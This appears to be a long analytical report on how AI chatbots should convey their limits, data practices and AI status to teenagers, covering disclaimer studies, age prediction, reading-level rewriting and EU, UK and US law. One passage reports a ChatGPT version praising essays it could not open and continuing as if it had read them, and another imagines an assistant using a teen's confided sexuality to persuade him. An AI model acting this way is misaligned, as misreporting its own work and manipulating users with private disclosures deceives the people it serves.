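The most common warning is a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which stays on the screen whatever the user asks. Reinecke doubts that this is enough. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, she argues that people instinctively treat fluent language as the sign of a mind and trust a humanlike system more.

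The most useful experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), offers more support for a standing disclaimer. The participants were 400 online crowdworkers, not teenagers. Each answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus. Some people saw the advice alone, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or with the direct answer removed so that they had to work it out.

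These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally also less likely to follow good advice. The disclaimer was the only measure that helped people decide when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Removing the answer helped people stick with their own judgement, but they took much longer. Highlighting had the least effect on what people did. This may be because it marks words that the model could easily have replaced with others, even when the facts aren't in doubt. For example, it might mark "roughly" because "about" was almost as likely.

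The disclaimer's success is encouraging, but the participants answered only four questions in one sitting, while a teenager may see the same disclaimer every day for years.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) varied the position and boldness of disclaimers and found no significant difference in how much people said the disclaimers had influenced them. The 52 respondents were mostly highly educated, and the measure was poor, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version. One respondent said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence in it. If teenagers react in the same way, a disclaimer meant to make them careful could lead them to trust the AI more.

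A warning can instead be about one particular answer, such as "Check this dose against the packet." The advantage is that the user knows what to check and where. None of these experiments tested such a warning on teenagers, so the case for it rests on common sense.

An assistant can also state how confident it is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites several studies in which expressing uncertainty reduced people's reliance on a model. This helps only if the model expresses doubt about the answers it is likely to get wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the models of the time consistently failed to convey their uncertainty, which left people relying on wrong answers. A company should therefore measure how often its assistant is right when it says it is "fairly sure" before letting it use that phrase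 with teenagers.

Seeing the assistant make a mistake can be more persuasive than being told that it makes them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. But people notice inconsistency more readily than error, so a wrong but consistent answer may still convince them.

Teenagers may also draw the wrong lesson from a mistake. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) found that many Chinese middle-school students blamed wrong answers on their own prompts and tried to improve them. After several bad answers, they tended to ask fewer questions of that kind but didn't lose trust in the chatbot as a whole. Blaming the prompt is partly reasonable, since a clearer question often gets a better answer. But a pupil who blames herself for every error doesn't learn the assistant's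 limits. When the fault wasn't hers, the assistant should say, "Your question was clear. I got the answer wrong."

### Why warnings fade

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that users can become desensitised to disclaimers. The standing disclaimer is especially prone to this because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. Each good answer gives Hanna a little more reason to think she can ignore it. A more accurate assistant gives her more good answers, so she may start ignoring the disclaimer sooner.

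The value of a warning depends on where it appears, so adding more warnings is not enough to help teenagers understand what an assistant cannot do. Suppose an assistant answers 100 health questions and gets ten of them wrong. If all 100 answers carry the same warning, it doesn't help a teenager tell which ten are wrong.

| Answers that carry a warning | Share wrong with a warning | Share wrong without one |
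|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10% | No such answers |
| 80, including all ten wrong ones | 12.5% | 0% |
| 20, including eight of the wrong ones | 40% | 2.5% |

Putting a warning on every answer doesn't help Hanna tell right answers from wrong ones. With 80 warnings, she would be right to ignore seven out of eight, and she would soon get into the habit of ignoring them. A warning that is right 40% of the time is worth stopping for. But two wrong answers then carry no warning, and she may trust those more than if the assistant never gave warnings.

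The third row also requires the assistant to detect its own mistakes fairly reliably. If it can't, the company can base warnings on how much harm a wrong answer could do. An assistant can recognise a question about doses more easily than its own mistakes, and preventing one overdose justifies a few unnecessary warnings about medicines. The same warning on a question about the causes of the First World War would teach pupils to skip it.

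### Limits that change with each release

In June 2025 Amanda Guinzburg, a writer in New York, pasted links to her essays into ChatGPT and received lavish praise for them. According to Science News Explores, the version she used couldn't open most links. When she challenged it, it replied that it hadn't read the essays, then continued to respond as if it had. A notice reading "ChatGPT can't open links" would have helped her, but OpenAI has since updated the product, and the same notice could now mislead a teenager.

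Out-of-date warnings also make people less likely to believe the ones that are still true. In 2024, Bo and colleagues cited the assumption that language models are good at maths because they are computers as an example of an unrealistic expectation. The leading models are now very good at maths. If a notice still included a warning not to trust ChatGPT with algebra, Hanna would find out within a week that it was wrong, and might reasonably doubt the warning about medicines too.

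Asking the assistant what it can do isn't a reliable solution. Its training data may be out of date about its abilities, as it may be about its maker's data rules, so it may deny an ability it has gained. It may also claim one that the company has switched off in that app. Guinzburg's experience suggests that even after an assistant apologises, its next reply may not be any better.

Companies can reduce the problem by separating lasting limits from temporary ones. An assistant will always lack facts that nobody has given it, and a chat will always differ from a doctor's examination, so a permanent introduction can include both limits. Whether the assistant can open a link, read a photograph of a label or contact somebody depends on the version and the settings. As with data settings, the product should give the model a current list of these abilities, and the company should retest the model's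 answers at every release. The list should also include rules about what the assistant may discuss, so that it doesn't claim to be unable to do something that company policy forbids.

### A 15-year-old asks about a dose

Joel has a cold. An hour after drinking a sachet of cold remedy, he asks an AI assistant, "how much tylenol can i take for a headache im 15". Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Many cold remedies contain the same drug, and too much of it can damage the liver. Joel doesn't mention the drink because he doesn't think of it as medicine.

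A poor reply gives the correct Tylenol dose for his age and adds, "I'm an AI and can make mistakes. This is not medical advice. Please consult a qualified healthcare professional." This is all true, but it wouldn't prompt Joel to mention the drink, so he could still be in danger, and he isn't going to see a doctor about a headache. "I can't help with medical questions" would be worse, since he would probably just guess.

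A better reply puts the limits where he can act on them:

> Have you taken anything else today, even a cold or flu drink? Many of them contain the same drug as Tylenol, and doubling up can harm your liver. I can't see your packets or your medical history, so check the ingredients on both packets and don't take more than the label allows for your age. Ask a pharmacist or a parent if you're unsure, take other medicines or have a health condition. If you may already have taken too much, call Poison Control or emergency services now, even if you feel fine. I can't call for you.

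The reply opens with the question most likely to uncover the danger, as the practitioners' advice about order suggests. Joel can do something about the limit "I can't see your packets" because the packets are in the kitchen. The reply also refers him to someone he can reach this evening, and it doesn't include a general statement about mistakes.

It also gives no figure for a dangerous dose. One practitioner in Cha's study was alarmed by a chatbot that listed overdose amounts for a user who said they wanted to help someone else, because a young person could use the list as instructions. The assistant can't be certain that Joel only has a headache. If he writes that he wants to sleep for a long time, it should stop discussing labels, ask whether he is thinking of hurting himself, and urge him to contact a crisis line and get someone to stay with him.

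The company will have to rewrite the last sentence of the reply if it later lets the assistant phone for help, but it can keep the question about the cold drink.

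## Adjusting the explanation to age and reading level

The reply about Tylenol suits a 15-year-old who reads English easily. A 13-year-old who struggles with reading might give up after the second sentence, and a 17-year-old who moved to Ohio last year might not know what "doubling up" means. Calibration means fitting the content, wording, timing and length of an explanation to what the reader can understand.

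Adjusting an explanation to age and reading level works best as a series of steps. The writer estimates who the reader is, chooses the facts that every version must keep, writes a draft and checks it for lost meaning. Some readers then explain the draft in their own words, and the writer revises the parts they misunderstood. A language model can help with most of these steps, but is much better at some than others.

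### Three ways to estimate age

The simplest way to find out a user's age is to ask. Hanna gave her real age when she signed up, so OpenAI put her in ChatGPT for Teens. But children often lie about their age online, so some companies also try to estimate it themselves.

OpenAI's system for predicting a user's age may look at the general topics they talk about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave. It can also change, so an adult's account may move into ChatGPT for Teens after months of use. OpenAI admits the system isn't perfect, but the page gives no error rate.

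A chatbot can also pick up cues about a user's age from the conversation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used a model to find Reddit posts by teenagers, with instructions to treat a stated age, school life and parental control as strong clues. Slang and emotional tone counted as weak ones, which is sensible because many adults write that way too.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested how well chatbots use such cues. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 scripted conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, without logging in. Some messages stated an age, birthday or school grade, while others only hinted at the user's age, for instance by asking about a children's TV show. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was. When the scripted user was a child, any guess under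 13 counted as correct.

| Age of scripted child | Correct after a direct statement | Correct after one hint | Correct after six hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |

The chatbots did better with scripted teenagers, placing them between 13 and 17 in 78% of the single-message tests. But those messages were about things like Advanced Placement exams, which suit a 16-year-old better than a 13-year-old. The study also didn't test whether a chatbot could tell a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old, which a company would need to know before wording a notice differently for each.

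The chatbots didn't act on what they had worked out. Four of the five companies bar children under 13, and Google admits them only with a parent's consent. Yet no chatbot ended the conversation in any of the 720 tests with a scripted child. In two tests, the chatbot suggested talking to an adult, though not about whether the child should be using the chatbot.

Between 27% and 33% of the assistants' replies to scripted children used childish language, such as emojis and slang, compared with at most 5% of their replies to teenagers and adults. Meta AI often used such language early in a conversation, but on average it didn't guess that the user was under 13 until the script stated an age.

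The researchers call this "willful ignorance". A more mundane explanation is that nobody had instructed the models to do anything about a child. The researchers' own prototype is consistent with this. They told a Gemini model to track the user's likely age and to end the chat if it became confident that the user was under 13. In 60 tests where the child stated their age directly, it recognised the child in 59 and ended all 59 conversations. So the companies could have acted, at least when a child gave an age. The findings apply less to Hanna because she logs in, and OpenAI was still rolling out its age prediction system for accounts in January, the month the tests ended, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

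### What a wrong guess costs

More elaborate systems make fewer mistakes. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must support its guess about whether a user is a minor with quotations from the conversation. It must also check that each clue is about the speaker, so that a parent asking about a child's homework isn't counted as a pupil. In tests on artificial Chinese conversations, the system found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the users it labelled as minors were minors. With only a plain instruction, the same model's figures were 88% and 83%. People also find the task hard. Fifty adults who read 40 of the conversations, many chosen for difficulty, were right 73% of the time.

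The 94% figure depends on half the test conversations coming from minors. If only one user in ten were a minor, the same error rates would result in about 146 flagged users per 1,000, 56 of them adults.

An adult whom OpenAI has wrongly moved into ChatGPT for Teens can stay there, with more filtering and some features limited, or prove their age to Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. This is fairly careful, but the adult still has to show their face or ID to a company they didn't choose. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many affected adults minded this and the insult of being mistaken for a teenager more than the extra click.

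Age prediction also uses data from all users, including those whose age it predicts correctly. If a company guesses Hanna's age from what she talks about and when, it has to explain that to her too.

Age is a poor guide to reading level, since a third of American eighth-graders read below "Basic". Spelling could mislead a system even more. The prototype in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* stopped six conversations based on a single hint each. All six were with scripted 5-year-olds, whose misspellings had made the model more confident. An adult who has dyslexia or is learning English could cause a system to stop a conversation for the same reason.

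An assistant that knows a user's age may still give an unsuitable reply. In tests described in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), researchers told a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that the user was a teenager and then asked for recommendations. The model did worse when the request didn't contain a warning word such as "explicit" or "vulgar", even when they stated an exact age, such as thirteen. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models passed harm-related checks only 2.7 percentage points more often in scenarios about teenagers than in matching ones about adults.

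These drawbacks may be justified when the aim is to keep a 13-year-old out of a sexual role-play. OpenAI has said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict, and some laws push companies in the same direction. The drawbacks are much harder to justify for choosing between two wordings of a notice, because an adult mistaken for a child would at worst read a simpler sentence.

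### Whether models can write to a reading level

*Assessing ChatGPT's Efficacy in Interpreting Privacy Policies* describes an early test in which ChatGPT-4 made only 56 of 102 policies more readable and made some of the others less readable.

Later models came closer to the target grade level. Google's LearnLM Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, asked five models to rewrite texts at set grade levels. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by one grade on average, and the others missed by 1.7 to 2.5. The rewritten texts kept 88% to 96% of the original concepts. Gemini kept 94%, which is good for a school text but risky for a notice. A model that lost facts at that rate would drop at least one from a five-fact notice about a quarter of the time.

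Writing from scratch seems to be harder. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models for passages at five levels of difficulty and scored them by averaging four readability formulas. A single request produced the right level only 21% to 32% of the time. Passages meant for grades 6 to 8 came out too easy, while those meant for grades 10 to 12 came out about six grades too hard. A company that asked for a notice for 17-year-olds might therefore get one written at a graduate student's reading level.

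Zhou and colleagues then had the model edit existing passages in a loop. Ordinary software scored each passage, the model replaced some words or reworked some sentences, and the software accepted the edit only if it improved the score and kept enough of the names, numbers and keywords. The passages reached the right level in 93% to 99% of cases, usually after one or two rounds of edits.

As Zhou and colleagues point out, this claim about difficulty is close to a tautology, because the software keeps editing until the score is right. Nobody asked people whether the passages were easier to read. The fact check also detects when a number disappears but not when "increased by 20 percent" becomes "decreased by 20 percent". A rewritten notice could contain the same kind of undetected error. "We use your chats unless you opt out" and "We don't use your chats unless you opt in" share most of their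 words, but if Hanna does nothing, her chats are used under the first and not under the second.

Models have done less well when people judge the results. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Adult raters who didn't know the intended reader guessed it correctly for only half the answers, and they took most of the answers to be for high-school readers. They guessed correctly for 79% of a smaller set of explanations that the researchers had collected from websites. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may do much better, but the method is still good because it tests the text on people rather than with a formula.

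Simplifying a text can also make its wording less exact. In *Classroom AI* (2026), a model tuned for young pupils replaced "atmosphere" with "air", which does little harm in a science lesson. But if a model replaced "reviewers" with "we" in a privacy notice, the notice would no longer mention the people Joel needed to know about.

The safest approach is for a person to list the facts, a model to draft the explanation, and a person to check the draft against the list. Checking is easier if each fact is written as a question with a definite answer, such as "Does training happen if the user does nothing?" A company has few enough notices to check them by hand.

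### One sentence for three readers

The sentence "We may use the content you provide to improve our models, unless you opt out" contains five facts: the company might use the material, the material includes everything the user types or uploads, the purpose is to train AI models (perhaps for other products too), training is on from the start, and the user can stop it.

A draft for a 13-year-old might read, "We use your chats to make this chatbot better. Don't like it? Switch it off!" This looks friendly, but it leaves out the word "may", uploaded files and other products. "Make better" is the same euphemism as "improve", and a reader could think that "it" means the chatbot. After checking the draft, a writer might produce these versions.

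| Reader | Wording |
|---|---|
| 13-year-old | Our company may use anything you type or upload to train its AI, even private things about your family. Training means using your words to help build new versions. This is on until you switch it off in Settings. |
| 17-year-old | We may use what you type or upload to train our AI models. This is on by default, but you can opt out in Settings. If we've already trained on a chat, opting out won't undo that. |
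| Second-language reader | This company can use your messages and files to train its AI. "Train" means: use your words to make new versions of the AI. This setting is ON now. If you do not want this, go to Settings and choose OFF. |

The next table compares what each version tells its reader.

| Fact | Original | 13-year-old | 17-year-old | Second-language reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company might use it, or might not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
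| It covers messages and uploads | Only if the reader knows what "content" means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The purpose is training AI | Hidden behind "improve" | Yes, explained | Yes, not explained | Yes, explained |
| It is on from the start | Implied by "unless" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user can stop it | Yes, but not where | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping doesn't undo past training | No | No | Yes | No |

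The second-language version uses "can" because learners might read "may" as a request for permission, but "can" makes it less clear that the company might never use a particular message. Two versions omit the last fact to keep the text short, although a 13-year-old is probably the reader most likely to think the switch erases everything. The company could tell her that fact on the settings screen when she moves the switch.

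A notice has to match how a teenager's account is set up, as well as their age and language. Hanna has linked her account to her mother's, so she can't change this setting herself. Even a simple notice would be wrong for her unless its last sentence was "Your parent controls this setting, so ask them if you want it off."

A 17-year-old who has just arrived from Brazil may be better off with a Portuguese translation of the version for their age than with a simplified version in the local language. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that rewrote Russian texts for language learners. The model reached the intended level in 45 of 60 texts, but the meaning drifted further from the original at lower levels. A translation can be readable without leaving anything out, though a fluent speaker should check it.

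### Developers' rules for addressing teenagers

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules on how an assistant should speak to teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced its Under-18 Principles, after the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The principles commit ChatGPT to putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging support from people offline, being transparent by setting clear expectations, and treating teenagers like teenagers, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults".

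The last of these is the most useful for anyone writing an explanation, and chatbots have failed at it both by talking down to teenagers and by treating them like adults. The emojis and slang in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* were condescending, or would have been to a 13-year-old. In the LearnLM Team's tests, an English teacher found that OpenAI's o3 treated a teenager like an adult, which the teacher called confusing and intimidating. But the commitment is a statement of intent and covers everyone from 13 to 17, so a writer still has to decide what would be condescending at each age.

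OpenAI has since put more effort into filtering than into explaining. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers other companies ready-made policies on six kinds of risky content, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic role-play. None covers how an assistant should explain itself. OpenAI recommends "teen-friendly transparency" but leaves each developer to work out what that means.

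ChatGPT for Teens, which followed in August, does include explanations. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), these state that ChatGPT is an AI and that it has no consciousness or feelings. The first claim is correct, but the second treats a disputed question as settled.

Other companies' rules mostly concern access, such as the minimum ages. Character.AI has also said that it estimates users' ages to keep minors away from unsuitable material. These rules don't specify how a chatbot should explain itself to the 14-year-olds allowed to use it. Google's advice to parents comes closest, but it is about what parents should say rather than what the chatbot should say.

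Critics doubt that ChatGPT for Teens lives up to OpenAI's principles. When it came out, experts said the company first had to prove it could be trusted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). In October, Common Sense Media, which had helped OpenAI with the policies for developers, judged the product an unacceptable risk that failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

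*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and wrote about harming herself for 15 minutes. The parent got no alert, and longer conversations of up to an hour didn't trigger one either. Some other safeguards worked. But if alerts are this unreliable, a notice telling Hanna that her mother "may get an alert" is only technically accurate, and rewording it for her age won't help. OpenAI has to fix the alerts or tell families that they often don't come.

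### One plain version or many personal ones

A model could write a different explanation for every user. *Enhancing the Accessibility of Privacy Policies Using Generative AI* describes a tool, built by students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, that asks for a user's age and education and summarises a privacy policy to match. They tried it on five students, too few to show whether tailoring helped anyone understand more.

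A company that uses a single plain version doesn't need to guess anyone's age and can test the text thoroughly before release. Regulators can read exactly what users saw, and many adults would benefit too. Plain wording needn't be condescending, because teenagers are more likely to feel talked down to by exclamation marks and emojis than by short words. A 17-year-old who already knows what "training" means would spend only about three seconds reading a sentence that explains it.

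No single example suits everyone. "Private things about your family" may help Hanna see that the notice applies to her, but a 17-year-old who uses the assistant for college essays might need to hear that it covers those essays. A plain English version also does little to help someone who barely reads English.

Adapting explanations to each user can leave some users with less information than others. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of medical explanations, GPT and Claude models wrote the simplest text for users under 18 and harder text for users with more education. That is reasonable as long as the facts stay the same. If they don't, Joel might be told about human reviewers while a classmate with the same settings isn't, and neither would know their explanations differed. If the classmate later complained, the company would have to find out what the model had told him.

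A company can get most of the benefit of tailoring without this risk by writing one core version, with the same facts for everyone who has the same settings, and adding buttons such as "Explain this more simply", "Give me an example" and "Read this in another language". Staff would write and check the text behind each button in advance. The reader judges for herself which version she needs, and can change her mind. A model can still answer her questions, provided it works from the approved text.

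Tailoring can also turn into persuasion. Suppose the assistant remembers that Joel thinks he is gay, and asks him to leave the training setting on because his chats could help it support other gay teenagers. Even if that is true, the assistant would be using something he told it in confidence to choose a reason likely to persuade him, and it probably wouldn't mention that the same chats could embarrass him. No experiment described here has tested how often this would happen, but a company makes it more likely by rewarding its system for every "yes."

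The examples can vary with a teenager's age and reading level, but the company should give everyone the same reasons for agreeing, the same reasons for refusing and the same buttons. It should judge each wording by how many teenagers can explain it afterwards. If more teenagers agree after reading a new version but no more of them understand it, the company should go back to the old one.

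## What the law requires minors to be told

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how to comply and discuss children at length.

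The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But the article binds any company that offers a chatbot in the EU, including American companies. Companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### That the assistant is an AI

Under Article 50, a company can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI. Most people recognise a chatbot without a label, so this exception could have covered most chatbots. The European Commission therefore interprets it as excluding chatbots that the general public can use, because the public includes children, to whom it may be less obvious that they are talking to an AI.

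Wherever a system may talk to children, the notice has to suit them, even if the company didn't design the product for them. For products aimed partly at children, the guidelines list six qualities. Notices should be:

- child-friendly, suited to the child's age, and easy for all children to understand and find, including those with disabilities;
- clear, and as simple and short as possible;
- easy to look at again, and available at the points where they become relevant;
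- in the official language or languages of the country;
- engaging, perhaps with pictures, videos or characters;
- spread out over time, so that children remember more.

Most of this fits the evidence on notices, and the third quality amounts to a just-in-time notice. The fifth needs care because a cartoon robot with big eyes might hold a 13-year-old's attention while making it harder to believe that nobody is there. The Commission itself warns against human-like representations that could mislead users.

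Under the guidelines, a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, nor is calling the product an "assistant". "This system uses LLMs" is also insufficient because it doesn't tell the user what that means for her. If Hanna lived in Dublin, her tap on "Agree" would not help satisfy Article 50.

In the United States, the states rather than Congress have made most of the rules. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists 12 state laws on companion chatbots as of 1 September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI. Washington's law also requires companies to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human, while several other states have that rule only for users who are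 minors.

Ohio, where Hanna lives, wasn't among the 12. General consumer law still applies in states without a chatbot law, and it can be a serious threat to companies. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. But a lawsuit after the event doesn't ensure that Hanna sees a notice when she uses a chatbot.

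The state laws also differ over which chatbots they cover. Five of them, including Colorado's, apply to any bot that simulates human conversation. California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025), applies only to a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this leaves it unclear whether the law covers general-purpose products. ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, since Hanna used the same account to get help with algebra and to talk about her troubles at midnight.

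### What happens to the data

In the EU, the duty to explain what a company does with a user's messages comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, not from Article 50 of the AI Act. When a company collects personal data, it must tell people why it wants the data, who will receive it, how long it will keep it and what rights they have. It must use clear and plain language, particularly for information addressed to a child. The GDPR's preamble sets the higher standard of language "that the child can easily understand".

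The GDPR also sets an "age of digital consent" of 16, which countries can lower to no less than 13. It is 16 in Germany and Ireland, 15 in France, 14 in Austria and 13 in Belgium. Below that age, a parent has to give or authorise consent. The age limit applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal reason for using the data, and companies often rely on a different one.

The GDPR allows other legal bases. A company can say it needs Hanna's message to perform its contract with her, because it can't reply to a message it hasn't received. Whether a 14-year-old can make that contract depends on national law. For training, a company may claim a "legitimate interest", which means it has weighed its own reasons against the user's interests and rights. The GDPR requires particular care over this when the user is a child. OpenAI has named legitimate interests as its basis for training in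 its European privacy policy. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that this basis can be lawful for AI models, depending on the facts.

Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes aren't consent, so a company couldn't treat Hanna's untouched training setting as permission. It has to justify the training on another legal basis, and she has a right to object. But that right is of little use to her if she doesn't know the training happens. The company's duty to explain therefore matters most when it doesn't ask for her consent, and the duty applies whatever the legal basis and however old she is.

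The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, which sets 13 as the age at which children can consent to the use of their data. It also has the Children's Code, which the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has applied since September 2021. The code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the services aren't meant for them. Privacy information must be concise, prominent and in language suited to the child's age, with a short extra explanation when each use of data begins. The code treats 13- to 15-year-olds and 16- and 17-year-olds as separate groups, and suggests letting both choose a simpler or more detailed version. Breaking the code isn't unlawful in itself, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account.

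The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main American law on children's data, doesn't require companies to tell teenagers anything. It covers only children under 13, and it requires companies to inform the parent, not the child. Before collecting a child's personal information, a company must send the parent a notice and get verifiable consent. Under rules that the Federal Trade Commission revised in 2025, the company needs separate consent to share the information with outside companies, unless the service depends on sharing it. The commission said that sharing it to train AI doesn't qualify for that exception.

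California will partly fill this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes a requirement that would help Hanna if she lived in California. A company must tell children with linked accounts, in clear and age-appropriate terms, that a parent may receive an alert about their safety. If it sends an alert because it believes suicide or self-harm is imminent, it must tell the child about that alert too.

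Under the California statute, if a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company may alert a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. It must not alert a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute is looser than that. A notice promising teenagers that a parent will always be alerted would therefore be inaccurate.

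### What the assistant cannot do

Lawmakers have paid much less attention to what chatbots can't do, even though a wrong answer about medicine can do more immediate harm than a data setting. None of the rules described here requires a company to tell a 15-year-old that the assistant can't check which tablets he has already taken.

Some laws come close by restricting what a chatbot may claim. Several of the 12 state laws bar chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals, and Colorado's also covers doctors, dietitians and lawyers. Adam's Law goes further and requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. These rules usefully prevent a false impression, but they wouldn't have helped Hanna find out whom to ask about her medicine.

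SB 243 requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". A teenager who reads this doesn't learn why a chatbot might be unsuitable or whether she is one of those minors. The warning seems to be aimed at parents, who don't learn much from it either.

### When the notice has to appear

Under Article 50, people must be told about the AI no later than their first interaction with it. The Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough. It expects reminders where the risk is higher, and its examples cover much of what teenagers do with assistants: conversations with children, emotional distress, health advice, and companions that people may become attached to. It doesn't say how often reminders should appear, and it warns that too many can cause "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing them.

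The Commission also wants a chatbot to identify itself whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it. This is probably the most useful timing rule, because it gives teenagers the information when they want it. It would apply if Joel stopped in the middle of a detective story to ask whether a person was really writing the replies.

Under SB 243, a company that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to an AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. This rule is easy for a company to program and for a court to check, but whether such reminders help is disputed.

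Adam's Law removes the rule that companies must repeat the notice every three hours. They must instead repeat it "periodically during extended interactions", with no set interval. The change makes some sense, because the law also limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Under those limits, a three-hour reminder would never appear.

However, there seems to be a gap between the deletion and its replacement. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws do, but the replacement doesn't begin until 1 July. For those six months, California may not specifically require companies to remind minors that a chatbot isn't a person, although companies would still have to tell anyone who could reasonably be misled into thinking it was. Nobody appears to have intended this, and a company that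 already shows the reminder has little reason to remove it. New York's reminder rule, part of an older law on AI companions, stays in force.

### Displaying a notice and making it understood

SB 243 requires its reminder to be "clear and conspicuous" but doesn't mention understanding, so a company can comply with a notice that no 13-year-old understands. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that the notice must be prominent enough for users to understand that they are talking to a chatbot. A court might agree, but even a very prominent notice can be confusing.

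Other rules do, in different ways.

| Rule | What the company must do | Standard for the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the AI Act | Tell users it is an AI by the first interaction | Clear and distinguishable; according to the Commission, easy for children to understand |
| GDPR | Explain the use of data when collecting it | Clear and plain language, particularly for a child |
| UK Children's Code | Explain the use of data, with short notices as each use begins | Concise, prominent and suited to the child's age |
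| COPPA | Explain the use of data to the parents of under-13s | Clear and understandable to the parent |
| SB 243 | Tell known minors it is an AI, with a reminder every three hours | Clear and conspicuous |
| Adam's Law | Tell children it is an AI, with periodic reminders, and explain alerts to parents | "Reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child" |

In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined TikTok €750,000 for breaching its duty to give users privacy information they could understand. TikTok had given its Dutch users, many of them young children, a privacy statement only in English. The case was easy because the authority didn't need to test anyone's comprehension to conclude that a Dutch child might not understand the statement.

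The Irish case was harder and is more relevant to chatbots. In September 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million for several breaches involving users under 18, only some of which concerned its explanations. TikTok had made teenagers' accounts public by default without making clear that anyone could see their posts, even people without a TikTok account. The teenagers could presumably read the word "public", but they didn't know what it meant for their posts, which is close to the difference between understanding a fact and appreciating it. A chatbot company has much the same problem if it tells Joel it uses chats "to improve our services" without mentioning that people may read them.

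In both cases, the regulator judged the text and how TikTok presented it, without having to show what any particular child believed. This makes the duty enforceable, because a regulator can read a notice quickly, but a well-written notice could satisfy the law even if most teenagers misread it.

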